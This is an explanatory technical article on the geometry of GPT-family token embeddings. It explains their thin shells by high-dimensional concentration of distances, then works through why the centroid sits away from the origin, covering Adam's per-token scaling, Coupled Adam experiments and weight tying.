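# Strange geometric regularities in GPT embedding spaces and how far standard theories explain them

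## Token vectors and how their geometry is measured

GPT models are neural networks that continue a text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. They compute with numbers, so a model first replaces each piece of text with a fixed list of numbers. If the list has 768 entries, the piece becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the model's whole vocabulary becomes a cloud of tens or hundreds of thousands of points. The points start at random positions, and training moves them to improve the predictions.

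The cloud of token vectors is oddly regular. Its points lie within a narrow range of distances from their common centre, which is away from zero, and words are close to their spelling variants. There is an enormous amount of empty space between the points, yet a model given an empty point as if it were a word produces a definition for it. Several theories from mathematics and machine learning, some much older than GPT, might explain parts of this. Testing them requires knowing where the vectors sit in the network and what each measurement captures.

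### From text to scores

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens: words, parts of words or single bytes, each with its own number. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words therefore end up as one token and rare words as several. The space before a word is part of the word's token. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" has the number 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space. These numbers contain no information about how the two tokens are related, so if their vectors end up close together, that is a result of training.

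The embedding matrix has V rows, one per token, and d columns, one per dimension. Row i, written e_i, is the vector of token i. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) describes looking up this vector as a multiplication. Token i is written as a list of V numbers, with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying this list by the matrix gives e_i. The lists are all at right angles to one another, but the rows cannot all be, because d is far smaller than V, so some overlap between token vectors is unavoidable.

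When a text starts with "Hello", the small GPT-2 fetches row 15496 of the embedding matrix and adds a second learned vector that stands for the position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each text position carries through the network. In each of the twelve layers, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, and both add their results to the stream. The last layer leaves a final vector h. The unembedding matrix also has one row per token, u_i, and the model scores each candidate for the next token by the dot product h · u_i, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The softmax function then turns the V scores into probabilities by dividing exp(h · u_i) by the sum of exp(h · u_j) over all tokens j. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch,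 part 32g*, shows the same path in a few lines of code. The newer models GPT-J, Pythia and gpt-oss handle position inside the attention step instead, so their stream starts as e_i alone.

Before each attention or feed-forward step, and once more before the scoring, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation. For a vector x with entries x_1 to x_d, let m be the mean of the entries and s² their variance. Entry k becomes

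g_k · (x_k − m) / √(s² + ε) + b_k

where g_k and b_k are learned numbers and ε is a tiny constant, 0.00001 in GPT-2, that prevents division by zero. Leaving g and b aside, (5, 3) and (50, 30) both come out as (1, −1), because the formula discards the overall size of the vector along with its mean. The fraction in the middle always yields a vector of length √d, give or take the effect of ε, which is about 27.7 in 768 dimensions. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) specifies root mean square normalisation, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction of m and divides by the root of the mean squared entry. Either way, normalisation acts on the copy that enters a layer, and the stream itself keeps its length. The size of e_i therefore still matters: the longer the vector, the more the later layers must add to turn the stream in a new direction.

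### One matrix or two

A model can use the same matrix for its input and output token vectors. Press and Wolf proposed this, calling it weight tying, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). It improved predictions and reduced the number of parameters in the recurrent networks of the time. They also noticed that the shared matrix develops more like an untied model's output matrix than like its input matrix.

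Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found the same in transformers. They took a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model, and fitted the best linear map from one matrix to another. After the fit, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity (a measure of shared direction, defined below) of 0.719 with the untied output vectors and 0.525 with the untied input vectors. The two versions were trained on different text, but a second comparison, of GPT-Neo with Pythia, also found the tied vectors closer to the output vectors. When they trained the tied model afresh, about 70% of the signal correcting its matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's signal by five moved the matrix towards the input type, but only from 0.216 to 0.222 after 10,000 steps, so the imbalance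 is a cause but its measured effect is small.

Measurements of GPT-2's single matrix therefore mostly describe output vectors, and they may not apply to the input vectors of an untied model. Guha found that in untied models, a token's input and output vectors are close to perpendicular. In OLMo, which is untied, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 between the two vectors before any fitting.

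### Length, distance and direction

The norm of a vector, ‖x‖, is its length, √(x_1² + … + x_d²). The Euclidean distance between x and y is the norm of x − y. Cosine similarity, x · y divided by ‖x‖ ‖y‖, compares directions and ignores length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The centroid μ is the average of all token vectors, (e_1 + … + e_V) / V. An imaginary vocabulary of four tokens in two dimensions is enough to show how these measures can differ. Its centroid is (4, 3), with norm 5.

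| Token | Vector | Norm | Vector minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | 5.83 | (1, 0) |
| B | (3, 3) | 4.24 | (−1, 0) |
| C | (4, 4) | 5.66 | (0, 1) |
| D | (4, 2) | 4.47 | (0, −1) |

B and C point in exactly the same direction, so their cosine is 1, although they lie 1.41 apart. Subtracting the centroid from both leaves the distance at 1.41 but lowers the cosine to 0. Over all six pairs, the average cosine is 0.97 before the subtraction and −0.33 after it. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* compares embeddings to map coordinates that refer only to each other. This is right for distances, but norms, cosines and the dot products the network computes with depend on where zero lies. The cloud's position is therefore as much a property of the model as its shape.

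Anisotropy means that the vectors are spread unevenly across directions and share a common one. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it by the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and by the ratio of the average vector's norm to the average norm. Both measures are near 0 for an even spread and near 1 for a strong common direction. For the four tokens, they are 0.97 and 0.99. When all vectors have the same length, the average cosine over a large vocabulary is nearly the square of the ratio, so the two measures carry the same information.

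A third measure, IsoScore, ignores the position of the centroid. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses it, following Rudman and colleagues, who object that isotropy properly means variance spread evenly over the dimensions. Tokens A to D vary equally along both axes, so they get a perfect IsoScore of 1. The same cloud can therefore count as extremely anisotropic in one paper and fully isotropic in another. Below, anisotropy means that vectors share a direction.

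The norm of the centroid is a poor substitute for either, because it grows with the scale of the whole matrix. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured it for six models, got 21.99 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.35 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and concluded that gpt-oss has some sixty times more anisotropy. But the average cosine in the same table is lower for gpt-oss (0.05) than for Llama (0.13). If the rows of gpt-oss have similar lengths, these figures imply that a typical row has a norm of about 100, so a centroid norm of 22 is modest. Shravan is right, however, to subtract the centroid before looking for a token's nearest neighbours, because a shared direction raises all cosines together and hides the differences between them.

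### The models, and what access allows

Five models or families of models recur in this literature.

| Model | Tokens (V) | Dimensions (d) | Input and output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 50,257 | 768 | tied |
| GPT-3 | 50,257 | 12,288 | never released |
| GPT-J | 50,257 | 4,096 | separate |
| Pythia, eight sizes | at most 50,304 | 512 to 5,120 | separate |
| gpt-oss, two sizes | 201,088 | 2,880 | separate |

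Some embedding matrices have more rows than the tokeniser has tokens. GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki published in 2021, has 50,400 rows, but its tokeniser uses only 50,257 of them, according to its model card on Hugging Face. The other 143 correspond to no text. In Pythia, the number of extra rows varies with model size. The parameter counts on EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* model card imply 50,304 rows in the smallest model and 50,688 in the largest, although both use the same tokeniser. A centroid over all rows includes the unused ones, so a careful researcher excludes them or studies them separately.

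Whether a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices is also worth checking. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) kept them separate in *Pythia* because earlier work suggested that this makes a model easier to interpret. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) inspects two Pythia sizes directly and confirms that the matrices hold different values. Shravan lists gpt-oss-120b as tied and suggests that tying is part of the reason for its large centroid, but the configuration file on Hugging Face has tying switched off. OpenAI's own parameter count rules out tying, and with it that part of Shravan's explanation, because the 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together are enough for two full matrices (2 × 201,088 × 2,880).

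All the measurements above require the embedding matrix, which an interface that only returns text does not provide. With the weights, anyone can compute every distance in the vocabulary. They can also bypass the lookup and insert an arbitrary vector as input, an option that Hugging Face's software provides for GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) calls the gpt-oss models the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, so by that account GPT-3 and the language models between were not open-weight. Statements about the geometry of GPT-3 are therefore extrapolations, usually from GPT-2 or GPT-J, which share its tokens. Relating a vector to how often its token occurred in training also requires the training text, which OpenAI has not published for gpt-oss. Pythia comes with its training text and 154 saved stages of training per model, so researchers can track how the arrangement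 of its token vectors develops.

### What needs explaining, and what would explain it

The regularities are these:

- The token vectors of a model lie in a thin shell, at nearly the same distance from the centroid.
- The centroid lies well away from zero, so the vectors share a direction.
- Rare and unused tokens collect near the centre or at the edges of the cloud, among them many of the glitch tokens that make a model misbehave.
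- The nearest neighbours of a word are mostly its own variants in case, spacing and spelling.
- The names of the months form a circle.
- The tokens leave almost all of the space empty.
- Models give oddly specific definitions of points where no token lies.

One candidate explanation, which does not depend on training, is high-dimensional probability. Random vectors with many entries have almost equal lengths and are almost perpendicular to each other. Another is optimiser dynamics, since the update rule used in training can push all vectors the same way whatever the text is about. The under-training explanation is that a token's vector stays uninformative when the token rarely occurs in the text. The explanation from co-occurrence statistics is that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions,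 and superposition adds that they fit in more concepts than dimensions by making the directions nearly perpendicular. The manifold hypothesis holds that the tokens lie on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Normalisation discards the length of vectors, so it might turn very different points into similar inputs to the layers.

A theory explains a regularity if it predicts the measured number or pattern, and if the pattern is absent where the theory's conditions do not hold. The second requirement rules out many plausible explanations. For dozens of models, Guha computed the average pairwise cosine plus two standard deviations, and the models fell into two groups, above 0.2 and below 0.1. Tying may contribute to the high scores, since nearly all the models in the high group tie their matrices, but other factors must contribute too. The two gpt-oss models are untied and score 0.23 and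 0.28, while Google's Gemma 2 27B is tied and scores 0.09. The easiest test of this kind is to compare a trained matrix with a matrix of random numbers of the same shape, which Shravan did for each of his six models. The random matrices lack the clusters of spelling variants found around words in the trained ones, but they do have the near-right angles between unrelated tokens, so those angles exist before a model has seen any text.

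## Why token vectors lie in thin shells

GPT-J's 50,257 token vectors all have nearly the same length, about 2, according to *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Their distances from the centroid, which is 1.718 from the origin, also fall in a tight band, with a mean of 1.003 and 97% of them between 0.9 and 1.1. Some 1,000 "inliers" are closer to the centroid, the closest at 0.06, and about 500 outliers are further away, the furthest at 1.3. In a random sample of 10 million pairs, the distance between two tokens averaged 1.419 and also varied little, although the extremes were 0.043 and 1.752.

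At first, mwatkins read this as two shells, one around the origin and one around the centroid, with the tokens confined to the region where they overlap, which looks like a doughnut in a three-dimensional sketch. The narrow spread of distances between tokens seemed to need a further cause, "a kind of repulsion". Commenters replied that a random cloud with no structure has shells like these.

### A shell around every point

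One of them, Dmitry Vaintrob, proposed treating the tokens as random draws from a Gaussian, the bell-curve distribution, in many dimensions. Write each token vector as x = μ + z, where μ is the centroid and the d entries of z are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Such a cloud is isotropic, meaning equally wide in every direction. The squared distance of x from any fixed point p is then

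‖x − p‖² = ‖z‖² + 2 z · (μ − p) + ‖μ − p‖²

The first term is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so it averages dσ². High and low values largely cancel in such a long sum, so its standard deviation is only √(2/d) of its mean, or 2.2% for GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. The second term averages zero, and its standard deviation is at most 1/√d of the expected total, or 1.6%, wherever p lies. The third term is the same for every token. So all tokens are at almost the same distance from p, about √(dσ² + ‖μ − p‖²).

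This argument holds for any p, so the cloud lies in a thin shell around every point in space, including the origin and the centroid. When mwatkins objected that the tokens do lie where the two original shells overlap, Carl Feynman answered that they lie in infinitely many shells, so these two are nothing special. Another commenter, leogao, showed the effect in a few lines of code by drawing 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 1 and adding 3 to every entry. The norms clustered around 100 and the distances from the centroid around a much smaller value, which is √1,000, or about 32, by the formula.

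When d is large, a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud has almost no points near its centre, even though its density is highest there, because the amount of space at distance r from the centre grows as r to the power d − 1. The number of points at each distance is proportional to this amount of space multiplied by the density, which falls towards zero far from the centre. The product peaks sharply at r = σ√(d − 1), so most points lie in a thin shell around that radius.

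This effect is generally called concentration of distances. As the dimension grows, the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points from a Gaussian with σ = 1. In 300 dimensions, none of the distances was below 20 and most were around 25, whereas in three dimensions such distances start near zero.

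For GPT-J, the formula predicts an average norm of √(1.718² + 1.003²) = 1.99, and the measured value is about 2. Two tokens drawn independently from the cloud should be √2 × 1.003 = 1.418 apart, and the measured mean is 1.419. These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because in any cloud the mean squared norm equals the squared norm of the centroid plus the mean squared distance from the centroid. The imaginary tokens A to D, for example, have squared norms of 34, 18, 32 and 20, which average 26, or 5² + 1². Similarly, the mean squared distance between tokens is always about twice the mean squared distance from the centroid. So if the shells are thin, the average norm and the average distance between tokens must be near 1.99 and 1.42. The high dimension explains why the shells are thin. Tokens A to D are all exactly 1 from their centroid, but because they lie in only two dimensions,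 their norms range from 4.24 to 5.83.

The second identity also shows that repulsion isn't needed to explain the large average distance between tokens, because no rearrangement of the tokens within their shell can raise their mean squared distance. Repulsion would produce a shortage of close pairs, but GPT-J has an excess. In a random cloud of this size and dimension, the closest of 10 million pairs would be about 1.34 apart, far more than the 0.043 that mwatkins found.

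### Right angles by default

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second random vector of length 1 is that vector's first entry. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so the squared cosine averages 1/d. The cosine averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the same value. This is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of small GPT-2 and 0.016 in GPT-J, where a typical pair is less than one degree from a right angle. Vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, chosen by coin flips, behave the same way, so the distribution need not be Gaussian. Creon levit used such vectors in a comment on mwatkins's post.

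*Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), a follow-up post by mwatkins, provides a small check on real tokens. mwatkins moved in a straight line from the vector of " radio" to that of " laundry". The two tokens are 1.028 and 1.071 from the centroid, and their midpoint is 0.751 from it. If the two directions from the centroid were exactly perpendicular, the midpoint would be 0.742 from it. The difference implies an angle of 88.7 degrees (a cosine of 0.023). Across all 45 pairs of ten words, the distance to the centroid fell to about 0.7 near the midpoint, as expected for perpendicular vectors of length 1.

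These angles are measured from the centroid. GPT-J's vectors are far from perpendicular when measured from the origin, because they all contain the same offset of 1.718. The published distances imply an average cosine of about 0.75. In models with a small offset, the vectors are nearly perpendicular even without subtracting the centroid. Guha found that the cosines in such models closely resemble those of the random starting matrix, apart from a slight shift to positive values and a longer tail of related tokens.

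Near-perpendicularity also explains the doughnut. A token's displacement from the centroid is almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid, as it is to nearly any other fixed line. The tokens therefore lie near the equator of the small shell, where the large shell intersects it. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever axis one picks, so this region is not special. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that two spheres in 4,096 dimensions intersect in another sphere with one dimension fewer, so the overlap is not a ring.

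### Why the space is empty

No vocabulary of a realistic size can fill such a space, however training arranges it. Halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2 to the power d, which has more than 1,200 digits for GPT-J. A vocabulary would need at least that many tokens to have one within 0.5 of every point in the ball of radius 1 around the centroid. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, and the 201,088 of gpt-oss would make no noticeable difference. Even balls of radius 0.99 around all of GPT-J's tokens would together cover less than a ten-trillionth of the ball of radius 1.

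The emptiness is hard to notice in a list of nearest neighbours, because every point has a nearest token, even if it is far away. In a random cloud with GPT-J's dimensions, a random point at distance 1 from the centroid would be about 1.37 from the nearest token, only slightly closer than the distance of about 1.42 to a typical token. A random matrix produces the same emptiness as a trained one, so the emptiness contains no information about language.

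### The shells are too thick

The isotropic Gaussian does not account for how thick the shells are. The comparison below is a new calculation from the published figures, not one made by mwatkins or the commenters. The calculation for the right-hand column takes the centroid and the average distance from it as given.

| GPT-J | Measured | Isotropic Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Average norm | about 2 | 1.99 |
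| Average distance between tokens | 1.419 | 1.418 |
| Standard deviation of the distance from the centroid | roughly 0.046 | 0.011 |
| Range of norms | 1.74 to 2.24 | 1.93 to 2.05 |
| Smallest distance in 10 million pairs | 0.043 | 1.34 |
| Largest distance in 10 million pairs | 1.752 | 1.50 |

The 0.011 is σ/√2, with σ = 1.003/√4,096. The 0.046 is an estimate based on 97% of a normal distribution lying within 2.17 standard deviations of its mean. In the follow-up, mwatkins puts the share of tokens within 0.1 of the unit sphere at 95%, which would raise the estimate to 0.051. Either way, the real shell is at least four times as thick as predicted. In the predicted cloud, a distance of 0.9 or 1.1 is about nine standard deviations from the mean, so no tokens should lie outside that range, but 1,500 do.

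A small group of abnormal tokens could inflate the estimate, because it depends on the tails. But ordinary words are also more spread out than predicted. The token " laundry" is 1.071 from the centroid, which is six predicted standard deviations above the mean.

One possible reason is that the cloud is wider in some directions than in others. Fewer directions then contribute substantially to the sum of squares, so high and low values cancel less well. If this were the only reason, GPT-J's shell would be as thick as that of a cloud with about 190 to 240 equally wide directions, instead of 4,096. Another possible reason is that the tokens differ in scale, with some drawn from a slightly wider cloud than others. Differences of about 4.5% between tokens would be enough to explain the thickness.

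Cosines between tokens, measured after subtracting the centroid, can distinguish the two explanations because they don't depend on length. Unequal directions alone would give these cosines a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.016 for unequal tokens alone. The cosine of 0.023 for " radio" and " laundry" is compatible with both, but anyone with GPT-J's weights could run the test on the whole vocabulary.

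Studies of other models also find differences between tokens and link them to word frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that rarer words stay closer to their random starting vectors even at the end of training. A trained matrix therefore mixes tokens that training has moved by very different amounts, so a single Gaussian describes it poorly.

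The norms also depend on the type of matrix. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 steps of training OLMo-1B on 20 billion tokens of text, the norms of the untied input vectors were still between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial values. A Gaussian fits such a matrix well because its entries started as random numbers and training has changed them little. In the output matrix and the tied matrix, the norms already rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens.

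GPT-2 has a tied matrix, and its shell is indeed thick. In the small model, Luisto measured a mean norm of 3.96 and a standard deviation of 0.44, or 11% of the mean. An isotropic Gaussian with 768 dimensions and the same average cosine would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the lower dimension accounts for only a small part of the thickness.

Nielsen and colleagues provide a stricter test of whether high dimension is enough. They measured the distances between output vectors in five models, all with 4,096 dimensions. The distances concentrated away from zero in Pythia and OPT, but spread all the way down to zero in OLMo, Mistral and Llama. So the random cloud is a good first approximation for some trained matrices but a poor one for others of the same width.

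### What dimension leaves unexplained

The largest discrepancy is the offset of the cloud's centroid from the origin. Concentration produces shells around the origin wherever the cloud lies, so it cannot explain this offset. If training had left the tokens as independent random vectors of length 2 around the origin, their centroid would typically lie 2/√50,257, or 0.009, away from it. The real distance is almost 200 times as large. Vaintrob, who proposed the random model, called the size of the mean unexpected. The cause has to lie in how the model was built or trained. Xiao noted in *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?* that GPT-J's original code adds a constant vector to every token by default, which is one possible cause.

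A random cloud would not contain the inliers either. Even with the wider estimate of 0.046, a token 0.06 from the centroid is 20 standard deviations below the mean, and the furthest outliers are more than six above it. An inlier at the centroid is about 1.0 from every ordinary token, whereas ordinary tokens are typically 1.42 from each other. It is therefore the nearest neighbour of a large part of the vocabulary, which Nielsen and colleagues call a hub. This is how mwatkins and a collaborator first found the strange tokens among the inliers, many of them rare in the training text. When they sorted GPT-J's tokens into clusters, the same few tokens were closest to the centres of many different clusters.

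## Why the whole cloud sits away from the origin

The random numbers in an untrained embedding matrix average almost exactly zero. After training, the centroid can be further from the origin than a typical token is from the centroid. In 2019, Jun Gao and colleagues found that the token vectors of text-generating models crowd into a narrow cone on one side of the origin. They named this problem representation degeneration and proposed a training penalty based on cosines to reduce it. In 2021, Daniel Biś and colleagues showed that the cone appears mostly because the vectors share a shift away from the origin, and that subtracting their mean leaves a nearly isotropic cloud.

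Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to what they called the common enemy effect. At each position in the text, training moves the correct next token's output vector towards the model's final vector h, which raises that token's score, and moves all the other tokens' output vectors away from h. Nearly every token is wrong at nearly every position, so training pushes almost the whole vocabulary in the same direction.

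*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that this explanation is incomplete because it ignores how large the pushes are. Once their sizes are included, the pushes cancel exactly, so something else must cause the shift. The paper attributes it to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights.

### Why plain gradient descent cannot move the centroid

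Let t be the correct next token and p_i the probability that the model gives to token i. The training loss at this position is −log p_t. Written out with the scores h · u_i, where u_i is the output vector of token i, this is

L = −h · u_t + log Σ_j exp(h · u_j)

The gradient g_i is the derivative of L with respect to u_i. The first term contributes −h if i is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second term contributes h times exp(h · u_i) / Σ_j exp(h · u_j), which is p_i h. Together,

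g_i = −(δ_it − p_i) h

where δ_it is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Training steps go against the gradient, so the correct token moves by a multiple of (1 − p_t) h and every other token by the same multiple of −p_i h. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of all the gradients is −(1 − 1) h = 0. The pull on the one correct token is exactly as strong as the pushes on all the others combined.

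Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts η g_i from each vector, where η is the learning rate. These changes also add up to zero, so the centroid of the output vectors stays where it started, however far the individual vectors move. This remains true when gradients are averaged over a batch of text or when momentum adds a share of earlier gradients to each step, because both treat all tokens alike.

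Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales the update to each number in the matrix separately. For each number, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, called the second moment. It then changes the number by −η m / √v, where η is the learning rate, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives rare words larger steps than their small gradients would otherwise produce, which is one reason Adam suits language.

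A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose an untrained model gives "the", "cat" and "quokka" a probability of 1/3 each, the correct token is "the", h is (3, 6) and the learning rate is 0.1. At the first step, Adam's corrected averages equal the gradient and its square, so m / √v is +1 or −1 for each entry.

| Token | Gradient | Change under SGD | Change under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
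| the | (−2, −4) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| cat | (1, 2) | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| quokka | (1, 2) | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Sum | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.1) |

Under SGD, the centroid doesn't move, but under Adam it moves by (−0.033, −0.033), roughly away from h, because two tokens move down and only one moves up, all by the same amount. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 50,256 tokens would move down and one up, and the centroid would move by almost the full learning rate in every dimension. A real batch contains thousands of positions with different correct tokens and different final vectors h, so the pushes partly cancel. They accumulate over training only to the extent that those vectors tend to point in a common direction.

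After the first step, Adam's second moment, v, reflects how often a token occurs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v at ten points during the training of three models and found it roughly proportional to token frequency; a linear fit explained 85% of the variation on average. Adam divides by the square root of v, so it scales up a token's gradients 100 times more than those of a token 10,000 times as frequent. This fits a 2022 report by Yu and colleagues that the gradients of rare tokens cause the anisotropy.

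### Removing the offset by changing the optimiser

Coupled Adam, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same divisor, so their updates add up to zero again. The updates keep the overall scale that Adam gives them. Only the token matrix uses the modified rule, so comparing this model with one trained entirely with ordinary Adam isolates the suspected cause.

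The main experiments used the GPT-2 architecture with a tied matrix and GPT-2's tokeniser. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models of 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text, three times for each combination and optimiser. For the smallest model, they also trained the token matrix with SGD and momentum, at a learning rate 300 to 400 times higher to compensate for the missing division. These are the averages for that model after 20 billion tokens:

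| Measure | Adam | Coupled Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the centroid | 2.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Norm of the centroid / average token norm | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Isotropy | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Word-similarity correlation (× 100) | 5 | 57 | 54 |
| Test loss | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

With the same architecture and training text, the offset appears under the rule that can move the centroid and nearly disappears under the two that cannot. So the explanation passes both parts of the test for a theory, because it predicts the pattern and the pattern nearly disappears where the explanation's conditions fail. But it doesn't predict the value of 0.82, which depends on the whole course of training.

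The isotropy score in the table is based on the sum of exp(c · e_i) over all tokens for each principal direction c of the matrix. The score is the smallest of these sums divided by the largest, so a score of 1 means that the sum is the same for every principal direction. Because of the exponentials, the score also depends on the length of the vectors. In a variant of Coupled Adam with a learning rate about 5.7 times higher for the token matrix, the vectors were so long that the score fell to 0.01, even though the relative norm of the centroid was only 0.06. The relative norm is therefore the safer measure of a shared direction.

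Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured word similarity by correlating the cosines of word pairs with human ratings from four collections. A strong common direction makes all cosines alike, so just subtracting the centroid from the ordinary Adam vectors might produce some of the gain from 5 to 57. Their results don't include that comparison. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters, where the offset was smaller to begin with, the correlation rose only from 54 to 67.

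In the small model, the correlation between the length of a token's vector and the token's frequency is −0.66 under ordinary Adam and +0.77 under Coupled Adam. So the reported rule that frequent tokens have shorter vectors is partly a product of the optimiser. Lengths measured from the origin include the common shift.

In the small models trained with ordinary Adam, the relative offset grew with the amount of text. In the 125-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.75 and then 0.82. It was smaller in larger models, at 0.73 in the 760-million-parameter model after 20 billion tokens. In single runs with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, on a different dataset and a more modern architecture, it stayed between 0.40 and 0.45.

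The explanation accounts for only part of the offset in these larger runs. After 210 billion tokens, the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained with Coupled Adam still had a relative offset of 0.14, against 0.41 with ordinary Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the remaining offset, because each vector in a tied matrix also receives gradients from its use as an input, and these need not add up to zero. They did not test this by untying the matrix. Reducing the offset also does not always improve predictions. With roughly the amount of text that makes best use of the computing budget, both larger models did slightly worse under Coupled Adam (a loss of 2.273 instead of 2.257 for the larger one). With four times as much text, they did very slightly better.

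### Which optimisers keep the mean, and why the model may not care

Other optimisers besides Coupled Adam also keep the mean output vector in place. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proved that every optimiser whose steps add up past gradients with the same weights for all tokens preserves this mean. SGD and the usual forms of momentum are examples. Shampoo and Muon, two newer optimisers that transform the gradient matrix as a whole, preserve it too. Adam and its relatives RMSProp, AMSGrad and Adafactor do not, and neither do Lion and sign descent, which use only the signs of their inputs. In practice, this property of Muon matters little, because developers who use Muon for the hidden layers usually train the output layer with AdamW, a version of Adam.

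For the methods that rescale each number separately, Kar derived the exact movement of the centroid at every step. In dimension j, it is

change in μ_j = −η Cov_i(d_ij, M_ij)

where M_ij is the momentum of token i, d_ij is the factor by which the optimiser scales it, and the covariance runs over the vocabulary. The formula follows from the zero sum. The change in the centroid is −η times the average of d_ij M_ij, and since the M_ij average zero, that average equals their covariance with d_ij. In the first dimension of the three-token example, the values of M are −2, 1 and 1 and the scaling factors are 1/2, 1 and 1. The products −1, 1 and 1 average 1/3, which gives a movement of −0.033, as in the table.

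The covariance also explains why the drift can continue late in training. Near the end, each token's gradients average roughly zero over time. If its divisor were constant, its scaled gradients would too, and differences in frequency alone would no longer move the centroid. But the divisor varies. While a rare token is absent, it receives a small push away from h at each step, and its second moment decays, so Adam divides these pushes by shrinking numbers. When the token appears, its large gradient enters the second moment immediately, so Adam divides the strong pull toward h by a large number. This scaling gives the pushes more weight relative to the pull, so the two no longer cancel.

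Kar checked the result on a single softmax layer with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred, and 32-dimensional inputs with a nonzero mean. After 300 steps, the mean output vector had moved by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, under the six methods that should preserve it. Under the other six, it had moved by 0.36 (Lion) to 1.4 (sign descent), with Adam at 0.66. The learning rates differed between methods, so these distances can't be used to rank them.

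If the output matrix is separate from the input matrix, this movement doesn't affect the model's predictions. Adding the same vector c to every output vector changes every score by the same amount, h · c, and the resulting factor exp(h · c) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network is also unchanged, again because the gradients of the scores add up to zero. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at each step), a model with a drifting centroid and one with a fixed centroid would make identical predictions throughout training.

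So the loss does not correct the drift, which can become very large. Kar trained a small language model with an untied output layer on artificial text and recorded the average score over the vocabulary. It stayed at 0.00 under SGD and Coupled Adam, but fell to −46.83 under Adam when the second moment averaged over about 20 steps. With weight decay, it still fell to −16.04. A negative score means that the average output vector, together with a bias term, points away from the final vectors, which is consistent with the common enemy effect.

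The shift can still matter. Large scores can cause rounding errors, and some developers add a loss term that penalises them. When the input and output embeddings share one matrix, as in GPT-2, the shift also changes the input vectors and therefore the model's predictions. GPT-2's later layers then have to work with whatever offset the output side produces.

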